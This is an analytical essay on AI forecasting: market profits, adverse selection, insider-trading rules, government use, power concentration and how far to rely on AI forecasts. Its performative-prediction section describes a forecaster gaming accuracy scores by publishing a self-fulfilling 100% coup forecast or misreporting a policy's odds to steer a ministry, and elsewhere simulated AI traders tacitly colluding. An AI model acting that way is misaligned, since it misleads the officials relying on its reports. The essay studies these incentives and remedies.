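Busier markets can absorb larger bets. *Insider Trading In Prediction Markets* (Samuel, Leonard and colleagues, 2026) describes a French trader known as Theo who reportedly made over $80 million on the 2024 US presidential election, using polls he had commissioned privately. Bettors put billions of dollars into that election, and so much other trading helps to hide a large buyer. Theo's profit shows how much a well-informed trader could win, but it is little evidence of a lasting edge because it depended on a single election.

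Financial markets are larger still, so a large fund can trade far more money in them. The CFTC puts the notional value of the futures market it regulates at around $31 trillion in 2025, though notional value isn't the same as trading volume. An advantage of one percentage point a year on $10 billion is worth $100 million a year, so a much smaller edge than the founder's could earn much more.

### What the other trading results are worth

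The other trading results of 2025 and 2026 don't yet show anyone earning money on that scale from AI forecasts. FutureSearch says it has beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by margins similar to the 25% it claims over the stock market. FutureSearch sells forecasts, and Preseen was signing people up for a waiting list when Alexander wrote about it, so both companies benefit from such claims. Alexander says he believes the claims, partly because people who follow the trend had expected AI to reach this level in 2026 or 2027. That expectation makes them more plausible but doesn't show how much of the profit came from luck.

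Gu and colleagues reported simulated returns of up to 39%. These are easier to check because they come from recorded forecasts and prices, but they leave out price impact. In the thin market above, a trader who assumed she could buy 5,000 contracts at 60 cents would expect a profit of $500, twice the real figure.

### When the losing side leaves

Every dollar a trader wins on a prediction market comes from someone else. If ordinary traders expect whoever takes the other side to know more than they do, they may stop trading. Economists call the underlying problem adverse selection.

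Suppose an event is equally likely to have a 40% or a 60% chance of happening, and only AI traders know which. Ordinary traders buy and sell at random. A market maker can't tell the two groups apart, so she sets her prices to break even across all her customers.

| Ordinary trades for every 10 AI trades | Maker buys at / sells at | Ordinary trader's expected loss per contract | AI traders' total profit |
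|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 49 / 51 cents | 1 cent | 90 cents |
| 30 | 47.5 / 52.5 cents | 2.5 cents | 75 cents |
| 10 | 45 / 55 cents | 5 cents | 50 cents |
| 0 | 40 / 60 cents | – | 0 |

When the first ordinary traders leave, the AI traders' profits barely change. But each departure makes trading more expensive for the ordinary traders who stay, which gives them a reason to leave too. When only AI traders remain, the market maker's prices already reflect all their information, and they earn nothing.

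The exchanges say departures of this kind do happen. Samuel and colleagues quote a comment letter to the CFTC which says that uninformed traders demand wider spreads or withdraw when they think insiders are "picking them off". The letter is about people with stolen or secret information, and exchanges have a commercial reason to reassure customers that they keep insiders out. Still, an ordinary trader loses as much to an opponent who read 212 public sources as to one who stole a document.

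Many ordinary traders may stay anyway. Most Polymarket accounts have lost money, yet the markets have grown quickly. Someone who bets $20 on her own team may treat the expected loss as the price of entertainment. Alexander expects AI systems to end up competing with one another for sports fans' money. Traders who came to make a profit or hedge a risk are the most likely to leave, and their trades may be the more useful ones for everyone who reads the price.

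The losses could also fall on people who can least afford them. In its proposal, the CFTC warns that event contracts can concentrate losses among people who have less financial knowledge or are drawn to longshots, and that constant availability, small minimum bets and notifications may make trading addictive. These are the agency's preliminary views, not measurements, but they suggest that a lasting AI edge could do harm even if the total amount of money is small.

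### Would the gains concentrate or spread?

Information costs the same however much money someone invests with it. If an $8 forecast raises a return by one percentage point, it earns $10 for someone investing $1,000, barely more than it cost, and $10,000 for someone investing $1 million. Richer investors therefore have more reason to buy more and better forecasts, and the higher returns add to their wealth.

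*Investor Sophistication and Capital Income Inequality* (Kacperczyk, Nosal and Stevens, 2019) models investors who differ in how much information they can process. The more sophisticated ones learn more about risky assets, hold more of those that turn out to do well, and earn higher returns. The others respond by holding fewer of the assets where they are at a disadvantage, so they also miss some of the reward for taking risk. In the model, the gap in investment income widens when everyone's ability to process information grows, as long as the sophisticated investors keep their relative lead. So giving everyone cheap AI forecasts wouldn't necessarily narrow the gap.

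Even a modest edge in annual returns can add a lot to wealth, but the effect depends heavily on how long the edge lasts. Over 30 years, money that earns 4% a year grows to 3.2 times its original value, while money that earns 6% grows to 5.7 times. An investor who earns 6% for only the first three years and 4% after that ends up just 6% ahead of someone who earns 4% throughout.

Some of the gains could go to the companies that investors study rather than to the investors. Begenau, Farboodi and Veldkamp argue in *Big Data in Finance and the Growth of Large Firms* (2018) that large companies produce more data because they do more business and have longer histories. In their model, when computers can process more data, investors become more certain about large companies especially and fund them more cheaply, which helps them grow. AI forecasters might also favor large companies, or they might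 reduce that advantage by making it affordable to research small companies that human analysts ignore. The model can't show which would happen, because it was built to explain earlier improvements in computing.

Competition is the main force that would reduce what an edge earns. Suppose several traders in the thin market above have the same good forecast, and each buys the amount that is best for her given what the others buy.

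| Traders with the forecast | Final price | Profit for each | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0 cents | $250 | $250 |
| 2 | 66.7 cents | $111 | $222 |
| 4 | 68.0 cents | $40 | $160 |
| 9 | 69.0 cents | $10 | $90 |

As more traders use the forecast, they earn less and the public price gets closer to the true chance of 70%. Anyone, including a ministry that has never paid for a forecast, can then read most of it from the price for free. In this example, even a lone trader's activity reveals half of what she knows. Samuel and colleagues note that in standard economic models, a lone informed trader buys gradually to avoid moving the price, while several who know the same thing compete to buy first, so the price adjusts quickly.

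Alexander expects this process to go much further. He argues that if forecasting costs almost nothing, hundreds of AI agents could bet on every question, and markets could cover questions too obscure to attract human traders today. But each agent would still have to earn enough to cover the cost of its forecasts. In the table's market, an eleventh trader would make about $7, which wouldn't cover an $8 forecast. Obscure markets would need either cheaper forecasts or someone to subsidise the betting. Hundreds of agents built on the same few models would also repeat many of the same mistakes.

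The traders might not compete as hard as the table assumes. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated markets in which several informed traders were algorithms that learned by trial and error. The algorithms learned to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would. They kept their profits above the competitive level without any agreement, communication or intention to collude, and prices became less informative.

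Dou and colleagues found two ways this could happen. In some conditions, the algorithms learned to hold back and to respond with aggressive trading when the price suggested that another had stopped holding back. In others, the cause was flawed learning. After a few unlucky losses from aggressive trading, the algorithms stopped trying it, and because they all shared this bias, they all stayed cautious. In the two-trader row of the table, holding back to 2,500 contracts each would raise each trader's profit from $111 to $125 and leave the price at 65 cents.

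These simulations show a possible risk, but they aren't evidence about how today's AI forecasters behave. The simulated traders learned by trading repeatedly in a fixed group, while a language model that researches a question and places a bet may not learn from its rivals' reactions. New traders could also break up the arrangement. Regulators should still check whether prices are accurate, as well as how many firms are trading, because several AI traders may not compete the way several independent traders would.

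In prediction markets, competition currently looks like the stronger force because similar forecasting systems are cheap and widely available. The Roosevelt Institute estimated that traders who accept existing offers on Kalshi lost about 1.8% of the volume. At that rate, such traders would have lost about $450 million across all CFTC-registered markets in 2025, which is too little to change how a country's wealth is divided.

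A forecasting edge could concentrate wealth more in share markets because the sums are much larger, but the evidence is mixed. The hedge funds that gained from generative AI after ChatGPT's launch were mostly larger and older, which fits the models of inequality. But funds that used AI to choose trades lost their lead after 2017. Nobody has yet shown that an AI forecasting edge has made wealth more unequal.

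### What the rules reach

US insider-trading law doesn't require traders to have the same information. The Congressional Research Service explains that someone usually breaks it by trading on important non-public information in breach of a duty, such as an employee's duty of confidence to an employer. When the CFTC adopted its main anti-fraud rule in 2011, it confirmed that people in derivatives markets may trade on lawfully obtained non-public information without disclosing it first.

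An operator that works out a better forecast from public sources is therefore free to keep it secret and trade on it. Samuel and colleagues place Theo's private polls in the same lawful category. They defend the distinction between research and stolen information by arguing that profits from research pay people to make prices more accurate, while profits from stolen information don't fund any research and may discourage it.

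The law can still apply to people around an AI forecaster. In 2015 the CFTC took action against a gasoline trader who had used his employer's confidential trading plans to trade for himself. An employee of a forecasting company who secretly traded on its unpublished forecasts could be in a similar position, even if every source behind them was public, because the forecasts belong to the company. The company itself might breach a duty to a client if it traded on what the client's questions revealed, such as when a hedge fund suddenly asks 50 questions about one merger.

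An operator can lawfully keep its forecasts private, but publishing a misleading one may be illegal. Suppose its system gives an event a 70% chance, but it publishes a forecast of 50% to keep the price low while it buys. That could count as fraud or manipulation, although a regulator would have to show that the operator didn't believe the published figure. Anyone buying forecasts from a company that also trades should ask for a rule on when the company may trade and whether clients see the same forecasts it trades on.

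Kalshi's own rules go further than federal law by barring anyone with access to important non-public information about a contract's subject from trading it, even if they have breached no duty. A very broad reading might seem to cover private forecasts, but Kalshi is unlikely to use the rule against forecasters, because it told the CFTC that it wants to make it easier for people with an edge from "research, modeling, expert knowledge" to take part. One of the bills before Congress in April 2026 would ban the use of important non-public information on prediction markets. Its effect on AI forecasters would depend on whether a private analysis of public facts counts as such information.

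Position limits do apply to trading on public information, because they cap how much anyone can hold, however they got their knowledge. In the thin market, a limit of 1,000 contracts would cut a lone trader's profit from $250 to $90, and the price would rise only to 61 cents. With nine traders the same limit would change nothing, since each already buys 1,000. Limits therefore reduce profit most for an operator that knows something no other trader does, but they also keep more of that knowledge out of the price. Samuel and colleagues warn that limits set too low can make research not worth doing.

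Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, reports that from January 29, 2027, exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities. The rule doesn't limit what a skilled forecaster can earn, but the data could help the CFTC tell whether 20 profitable accounts belong to 20 competitors or to one operator.

Another 2026 rule concerns which events people can bet on. Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026) reports that the CFTC approved the final version on December 4. The June proposal treated contracts on terrorism, assassination and war as very likely to be against the public interest, because of the risk of leaks and the incentives they create. Keeping such contracts off US exchanges would remove one way for soldiers and officials to profit from secrets. It would also leave an operator who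 had an unusually good forecast of a war with no US market in which to reveal it, and with more reason to sell it privately to a government.

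## What a lasting edge would change in politics and government

A government that bought such a forecast of a war would gain only if it acted differently as a result. The same is true for a campaign, a lobby or a company.

### When better odds are worth something

Suppose a ministry can move emergency supplies to a border region for $4 million. If fighting breaks out and the supplies aren't there, the delay will cost $10 million, so moving them makes sense when the chance of fighting is above 40%. An AI forecaster is equally likely to raise or lower the ministry's analysts' estimate of that chance by 15 percentage points.

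| Analysts' estimate | AI forecast | What the ministry does | Gain in Brier score | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% or 45% | Moves the supplies only at 45% | 0.0225 | $250,000 |
| 60% | 45% or 75% | Moves the supplies either way | 0.0225 | Nothing |

The AI forecaster has the same edge over the analysts in both rows, but in the second row the ministry would have moved the supplies even without the AI's forecast. A ministry with no supplies to move would save nothing in either row.

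This helps test large claims about the value of forecasting. Turan, Hickman and Barrett (2024), in *Collaborative Intelligence*, quote Jason Matheny, head of the think tank RAND, as saying that one percentage point of accuracy in decisions like the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan would be worth tens of billions of dollars. If the analysts' estimate were exactly 40%, a forecast that moved it one point up or down would save the ministry an average of $50,000, or 0.5% of the $10 million at stake. With $4 trillion at stake, the same 0.5% would be $20 billion. So Matheny's figure is plausible for a decision that is almost evenly balanced, but if the estimate were 30%, the extra point would be worth nothing.

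Other users can act on a forecast more easily. A lobby that learns a bill has only a 5% chance of passing can spend its money on another bill, and a company that expects a tariff can order early. A campaign that learns a seat is safe can send its volunteers elsewhere. But the campaign most wants to know how much difference the volunteers would make, and it can't learn that from a forecast of who will win.

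### What happens if we do it?

A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event if another happens, which can mislead someone choosing what to do. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, the Democrats ask an AI forecaster about two possible presidential nominees, and it gives Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez a 90% chance of winning if nominated and Gavin Newsom 50%. The forecast may assume that the party would choose a socialist mainly during an economic crisis, when voters would blame the Republicans anyway. Her nomination would then be a sign of the crisis that helps her win, and the forecast wouldn't show that choosing her improves the party's chances.

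The numbers below are invented, but they show how Newsom could be the better candidate in every situation and still get the lower forecast.

| | Ocasio-Cortez | Newsom |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning in a crisis | 95% | 97% |
| Chance of winning without a crisis | 40% | 45% |
| Chance of a crisis if the party nominates this person | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of winning if the party nominates this person | About 90% | About 50% |

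The party's choice doesn't cause the crisis, so the comparison should use the same chance of a crisis for both candidates. If that chance is 30%, Newsom would win about 61% of the time and Ocasio-Cortez about 57%. This causal forecast reverses the advice, because it makes Newsom the stronger candidate.

Alexander reports that researchers suggest getting causal forecasts from conditional ones by asking about every combination of background facts that might matter, then comparing cases that differ only in the decision. Ten yes/no facts make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people to forecast but would cost about $8,000 with an AI at $8 each. At least one company does something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method would fail if the list left out an important fact. It would also mislead if the list included something the decision causes, because holding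 that constant would hide part of the decision's effect.

Causal forecasts are hard to test because history happens only once. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, get round this by using simulated worlds that can be replayed. They paused eight games of the strategy game FreeCiv and continued each one 1,000 times to find the true probabilities. They then asked 24 language models about the future, told them one thing that would happen, and asked again. When the new fact mattered, the models usually moved their forecasts in the right direction, but by the wrong amount. On average, the fact didn't make the forecasts more accurate, and no model beat a simple base rate taken from other games.

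The models also did worse than the base rate on many of the ordinary questions about FreeCiv, so they didn't struggle only with conditional questions. They did better with a simulated epidemic, where Lee and colleagues asked how many people would catch a disease after a vaccination campaign. All 23 models that answered every question beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine, but such a forecast is easy to beat. When there was no vaccine, only seven of 24 models beat standard epidemic equations. The models used little reasoning, so specialised AI forecasters might do better. For now, a health ministry that already has a good epidemic model should still prefer that model.

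### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also affect the event it is about. Researchers call this performative prediction. Perdomo and colleagues studied it in a 2020 paper on systems that learn from outcomes their own forecasts have influenced. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) define a correct forecast in this setting as one that matches the event's true chance once the forecast is public.

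When people act on a forecast, more than one forecast may be correct. Suppose depositors trust an AI forecaster and will withdraw their money if it puts a bank's chance of failing above 50%. The bank has a 5% chance of failing if they leave their money in and a 90% chance if they withdraw it. A published forecast of either 5% or 90% would then be correct. The forecaster's owner could decide whether the bank is likely to survive by choosing which one to publish, and no check of the forecaster's calibration would reveal this.

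When officials act on forecasts, sometimes every possible forecast would turn out wrong. Boeken and colleagues give a simplified example in which officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of a Covid wave is above 50%, and distancing always prevents the wave. A high forecast is then wrong because officials prevent the wave, and a low one is wrong because they don't.

Scoring forecasters for accuracy can reward them for manipulating the events they forecast. Suppose army officers are more likely to join a coup if they expect it to succeed, so that its chance of success is 40% plus half the published forecast. The only correct forecast is 80%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.16. If the forecaster publishes 100% instead, the chance of success rises to 90% and the expected score improves to 0.10. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that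 scoring rules that normally reward honesty can reward this kind of manipulation. A forecaster could gain from it if scored on live, public forecasts, but not if scored only on past events.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues found a partial solution in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023). For a yes/no event, if the forecaster's influence is limited, a scoring rule can bring the forecast with the best expected score as close as we like to a correct one. They also proved that no rule can do this with more than two outcomes, as in an election with three candidates.

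Boeken and colleagues solve the Covid problem by forecasting what would happen with and without distancing. Both forecasts can be correct as long as publishing them affects the outcome only through the officials' decision. If the forecasts also frighten people into staying at home without being told to, publication can again make them wrong.

Even then, ordinary scoring rules may not produce honest advice, because nobody sees the result of the option that officials reject. Suppose one policy has a 50% chance of working and another has 10%. If a forecaster reports both chances honestly, the ministry chooses the first policy and her expected Brier score is 0.25. If she falsely gives the first policy a 5% chance and reports the second honestly, the ministry chooses the second and her expected score is 0.09. Lower Brier scores are better, so she improves her expected record by steering the ministry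 to the policy that is less likely to work. Boeken and colleagues describe ways to fix this, such as tying the forecaster's reward to how well the decision turns out.

These results come from mathematical models, which can't show how much influence a real AI forecaster would have. That would depend on how many people trusted it and could act together.

### What governments have done with good forecasts

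The US intelligence community had a large supply of forecasts for a decade and hardly used them. In 2010 it set up an internal play-money prediction market, which the Good Judgment Project later beat on accuracy. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts on the market before its funding ran out in 2020. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) estimates from interviews that analysts cited the market or the Good Judgment Project's tournament in about two finished intelligence reports a year.

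Samotin and colleagues say the US intelligence community's prediction market was more accurate than traditional reports, but the evidence is disputed. In *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, Mandel (2019) notes that the comparison used probabilities that five analysts inferred from the reports, which they hadn't written.

To find out why the forecasts had so little effect, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew about the programmes. They classified 60% of the answers as about bureaucratic politics, 56% as about decision-makers' lack of interest and 48% as about doubts or ignorance of the forecasts' accuracy. Only 8% concerned a lack of transparency. No office was responsible for getting the forecasts into reports. One interviewee thought middle managers might fear a record of their mistakes. Another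 said that most important foreign-policy choices don't depend on whether an event has a 20% or 40% chance of happening. That objection holds if both figures lead to the same choice.

The interviewees' answers suggest that greater accuracy alone wouldn't have been enough to get the forecasts used. Many thought a senior official needed to ask for them. Sixty per cent supported requiring analysts to cite the forecasts and explain any disagreement, though others feared that analysts would treat this as a formality. The interviewees weren't a representative sample, and Samotin and colleagues counted an answer under a heading if any one of the researchers thought it fitted.

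Public opinion can end a programme too. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Precision-Guided Predictions*, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, closed a planned prediction market on Middle Eastern stability in 2003, one day after unveiling it, because people objected to "betting on death".

Other governments' platforms have had mixed success. When US intelligence officials announced another pilot, Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, cited Britain's Cosmic Bazaar as a success. It has since ended, Ingber reports in *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies*, based on an interview with Adam Siegel, whose company sells forecasting software to governments. Siegel also described Glimt, a Swedish site where the public answers questions from Ukrainian officials. He said some of the results go into Ukraine's analysis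 of public sources, and that Russia is almost certainly trying to corrupt them.

AI could remove some of these obstacles. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that an internal prediction market needs analysts from different desks to trade on the same question, which is hard when each is allowed to see only certain secrets. An AI forecaster working from public information doesn't need a crowd. It can also explain its reasoning, which officials found lacking in the earlier forecasts, according to one of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees. But someone still has to connect the forecast to a decision. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* describes an official with 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. A list of 100 probabilities wouldn't help someone with so little time much.

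When Mantic came out of stealth in August 2025, it believed that superforecasting had yet to really inform the strategy of governments and large companies (UKTN, *AI startup that predicts world events emerges from stealth*, 2025). The clearest government projects since then have been narrower. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine-NATO AI built to forecast Russia's front-line drone attacks from past data*, describes a model that predicts which types of drone will attack, where and when. Its developers have tested it on real data, and it is ready to connect to the army's systems. The Ukrainian defence ministry is also testing SPECTR, which uses front-line data to forecast enemy actions, according to KP.UA's *ШІ прогнозуватиме дії ворога* ("AI will forecast the enemy's actions").

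Unlike the AI forecasters in tournaments, these military tools draw on battlefield data that outsiders don't have. But their forecasts are easier to act on. A unit that expects drones tonight can move or prepare its defences, while a diplomat who learns that the chance of a ceasefire is 35% rather than 30% may do nothing differently.

Alexander expects political consultants to ask AI forecasters how a particular advertisement would affect a candidate's chances. That is a causal question, so a campaign would do better to test the advertisement on some voters first.

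Public evidence may miss the most important uses of AI forecasting. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (2026) found that intelligence agencies use AI to process data almost entirely in secret, and that British agencies are exempt from many of the rules.

### Would unequal foresight concentrate power?

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours argues that advanced AI could let a very small group make most of the important decisions about the future. In *Extreme power concentration*, it says it expects the best systems to give small groups the abilities of a large workforce, and warns that access to those systems could become very limited. Better forecasting would be one of those abilities. A group that predicted which officials would resign, or which opponents would give way, could act before anyone else understood what was happening.

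One of its invented scenarios shows how this could work. By 2032, a council of officials and AI executives directs most of the US government's important AI decisions, using systems built by one company. The president proposes blocking that company's merger with a rival. The council's economic models predict that blocking it would cause economic collapse and let China overtake the US, and the proposal fails. Ordinary people's AI advisers, most of them built by the same two companies, also defend the merger.

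To win in this scenario, the company only needs the president to believe a forecast about an option he then rejects. The forecast doesn't have to be accurate, because nobody will ever find out whether it was right. The company has power because it is the only trusted source, so an independent system of similar quality could challenge that power.

Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, also expects unequal access to the best systems and says this "favours abuse". It considers a future in which elites keep good information for themselves while everyone else's understanding gets worse. But it also imagines people having forecasts as good as a superforecaster's "on tap", which could make them harder to mislead.

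Cheap forecasts could spread power. Large institutions already employ many analysts, but a small state, a parliamentary committee or a newspaper usually can't, so an $8 forecast may add more to what it knows. An audit office could get a forecast of how likely a minister's flagship project is to finish on time, and publish it beside the minister's own estimate. A small state could get an independent view of a larger neighbour's threats.

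Even with equal access, some could benefit more than others. As with investors, the same forecast is worth more to whoever has more at stake, so a large state could gain more money from it even if a small one learned more. Some forecasts also help one side and harm the other. A storm warning helps people on both sides of a border, but a government that can forecast protests may use the forecast to arrest the organisers.

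How much a lead matters also depends on how fast events move. If general models are only six months behind the best forecasting systems, a watchdog can often catch up before a new law takes effect, but not during a bank run or a coup. 80,000 Hours accepts that competition could keep good AI widely available and that people now in power would resist losing it. On current evidence, AI forecasting looks more likely to spread than to stay with one operator, but that could change if a lab kept a much better system to itself.

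### Who should have access?

Several proposals treat accurate forecasts as a public good. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing the best AI capabilities widely when that is safe, and otherwise giving them to several trusted bodies, including Congress and auditors. Weather forecasting offers a working model of this kind of sharing. *UK government to use AI to improve global preparation for climate shocks* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Britain's foreign ministry and weather service are working together on AI forecasts to help other countries prepare for extreme weather.

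Bright Line Watch publishes AI forecasts about politics on a public page, along with each system's reasoning, and keeps questions there after they are settled or cancelled. Readers can see where the systems disagree, and a company can't quietly remove its failed forecasts.

Alexander thinks prediction markets could settle disagreements between AI systems, including systems that companies or governments have biased. A system that won money from the others would earn more trust, and people could read the market price without relying on any one system. This would work best for busy markets on events that people can observe. A market wouldn't settle the argument about the merger, because it can't pay out on what would have happened.

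| Who can use the best forecasters | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| One company or agency | Its owner gains most, and nobody can challenge its advice |
| Anyone who can pay | Rivals limit one another, but those with the most money and options gain most |
| Everyone can read one provider's forecasts | Knowledge spreads, but the provider gains influence over events |
| Watchdogs and the public can question several independent systems | Bad advice is easier to challenge, though the systems may share mistakes |

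The last arrangement protects best against concentrated power. The right to ask questions matters as much as the right to read the answers, because a government could publish hundreds of accurate forecasts and never ask about its own weakest policy. The systems should also come from different developers, to limit shared mistakes.

Publishing some forecasts immediately would still be a mistake. A public forecast that a bank will fail could start a run on it, but giving the forecast only to the bank's regulator would create the unequal access that worries 80,000 Hours. A reasonable compromise would be to give it to the regulator and a parliamentary watchdog at the same time, and to publish a dated copy once the danger has passed.

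## How far to rely on an AI forecast

Suppose the regulator receives an AI forecast that gives the bank a 20% chance of failing within six months, while her own analyst says 50%. The AI has the better record on questions like this. She could adopt the AI's 20%, or treat it as strong evidence and settle on a figure between the two. Philosophers have long debated the same choice for people who consult doctors and other experts.

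### Replacing a view or adding to it

Pre-emption is the view that a trusted authority's opinion should replace a person's own weighing of the evidence. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, traces the view to philosophers including Linda Zagzebski and asks whether it should apply to AI.

The main argument for pre-emption rests on the authority's track record. Suppose an AI system answers 80% of yes/no questions correctly, a person answers 65% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on 41 questions in every 100, and the AI is right on 28 of those. Unless the person can tell which 13 she has right, she does best by following the AI every time.

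Lange thinks the usual objections to pre-emption are stronger for AI than for human experts. An authority may have missed something a person knows, and an AI's impressive record can lead her to assume it has already considered everything. A human expert may hesitate or contradict herself, which warns people to be careful, but a machine may give no such sign. If the AI gives only an answer, a person who defers to it gives up her own reasons and gets none in return.

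That last objection is weaker for systems that explain their forecasts and cite sources. But *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning can lead people to regard it as a superior mind and defer to it more.

Lange prefers a "total evidence" view, in which the AI's answer is a weighty reason that people add to their own. He would have them defer by default but hold back in any of four cases:

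- The question is outside the area where the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same mistake.
- A person or another AI system of similar reliability disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider.

When none of these applies, the user defers, so Lange's rule is closer to pre-emption than its name suggests. It also doesn't specify how far to move when one does apply.

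*Experts or Authorities?* objects to calling an AI system an expert, because expertise requires understanding. It argues that the real authority is the combination of a system and a person who uses it well. But a forecaster can be accurate without understanding, and people can check its accuracy against outcomes. Understanding matters more when someone has to act on the forecast because, as de Neufville points out, decision-makers need to know why an event is likely and what would make it less so.

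### A rule for the weights

If an AI forecast is a probability, a person can move her own estimate part of the way toward it instead of having to pick a side, as she would with a yes/no answer. Under certain assumptions, a standard formula gives the best distance to move.

The formula uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 80% has 1.39 and 20% has −1.39. On this scale, a change from 1% to 2% is much larger than a change from 50% to 51%, because it roughly doubles the odds.

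Each forecaster's error is the gap between her log-odds and the figure that all the available evidence supports. Let s1 be the typical size, or spread, of the AI's errors, s2 the spread of the analyst's, and r the correlation between them. If neither is biased towards high or low forecasts, the best weight on the AI is

w1 = (s2² − r·s1·s2) ÷ (s1² + s2² − 2r·s1·s2)

and the analyst gets the rest. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, credit this result to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger. It makes the spread of the combined forecast's errors as small as possible.

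Suppose s1 is 0.6 and s2 is 1.0. If the evidence supports 50%, about two-thirds of the AI's forecasts will fall between 35% and 65%, and about two-thirds of the analyst's between 27% and 73%. The table shows what the regulator should conclude when the AI says 20% and the analyst says 50%.

| Correlation between errors | Weight on the AI | Combined forecast | Spread of combined errors |
|---|---|---|---|
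| 0 | 74% | 27% | 0.51 |
| 0.3 | 82% | 24% | 0.57 |
| 0.6 | 100% | 20% | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 130% | 14% | 0.57 |

At a correlation of 0.6, which equals s1 ÷ s2, the analyst's opinion is the AI's opinion plus some extra mistakes. She may have read the same reports and interpreted them less well. Her view then adds nothing, and pre-emption is correct. If her errors are independent of the AI's, her view should raise the forecast from 20% to 27%, even though she is less accurate. The choice between the two philosophical positions therefore depends largely on whether she knows something the AI doesn't.

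The 130% in the last row means going beyond the AI's forecast, away from the analyst's. This can make sense if the same reports misled both, but her more. But Radchenko and colleagues warn that when errors are highly correlated and the spreads are similar, a small mistake in estimating the correlation or the spreads can change the weights greatly. They found that limiting such extreme weights usually improves the result. A ministry that has only rough estimates should therefore stop at 100%.

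The formula also assumes that neither forecaster is biased, which may not hold for long. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) revisits Bates and Granger's original example, which combined two forecasts of airline traffic. The combined forecast's errors had a correlation of about 0.54 from one month to the next, so a forecast that was too high one month tended to be too high the next. An office that makes similar forecasts every month should look for such patterns and correct them.

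Averaging is also a poor way to use a specific fact. Suppose the analyst has lawfully learned that the bank's largest depositor has agreed to stay. If she is allowed to share this with the AI system, she should add it to the question and ask again, as Lange suggests. Otherwise she should work out how much that fact alone would change the AI's forecast.

Combining a weaker forecast with a stronger one can improve on the stronger one, as with the AIA Forecaster and the market price. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) combined forecasts from four language models with existing forecasts, mostly from markets and crowds, on 4,974 questions. The best model's Brier score was about 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts, but the combined forecasts scored 3.35% better than the existing ones. The models helped more where fewer people had traded or forecast. They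 had no access to search, so their contribution came from knowledge and reasoning alone.

When the models saw the existing forecast first, the benefit of combining fell by about half. The AI was the weaker forecaster in this study, so the result doesn't prove that a weaker person can improve an AI forecast. But the same reasoning suggests that the analyst should write down her own probability before she sees the AI's.

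### What people do with AI advice

People often put too little weight on a machine's forecasts after watching it make mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to use application data to predict how well business students had done. Participants could base a cash bonus on their own forecasts or on those of a more accurate statistical model. Those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Across five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet the people who saw both were among the least likely to choose the model.

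Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference among people who hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes. They asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. People moved 45% of the way towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, but only 30% if they thought it came from other people. In another experiment, national security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than the public did, which made them less accurate.

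Logg and colleagues note that people in Dietvorst's studies usually chose the model over the human forecaster if they hadn't seen either one's results. A ministry's staff may therefore trust an AI forecaster at first and lose that trust after seeing it fail a few times. Even a perfectly calibrated system will be wrong on about one in ten of its 90% forecasts, so staff should see its average score as well as its most memorable misses.

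In a more recent forecasting experiment, people gave similar weight to AI and human advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimates weights of 0.65 for an enterprise AI system, 0.55 for a personal one and 0.55 for a human expert. The true weight for the expert could plausibly be anywhere from 0.37 to 0.71, so the differences may not be real.

In the worked example with independent errors, putting 65% of the weight on the AI's forecast would be close to ideal. Putting 45% on it would give an error spread of 0.61, slightly worse than copying the AI. Giving the better forecaster modestly too little weight can therefore cancel the whole benefit of combining two forecasts.

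An early trial suggested that language models could help people forecast. In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people six questions, such as how many migrants would reach Europe by sea the next month (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024). People with a GPT-4 assistant made errors 24 to 28% smaller than people with an older model that gave no forecasts. Surprisingly, an assistant told to be overconfident and ignore base rates helped about as much as one given good forecasting advice, though it did worse than the other when the researchers excluded one unusual question. The trial used only six questions, so it is weak evidence of how much today's systems would help.

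More recent experiments show people accepting bad advice too easily. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested 3,132 people on small visual details in films, chosen because the AI usually got them wrong. In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time when they could consult it. In another, access to AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% but raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. Paying people for correct answers and fining them for wrong ones made them consult the AI less and do somewhat better.

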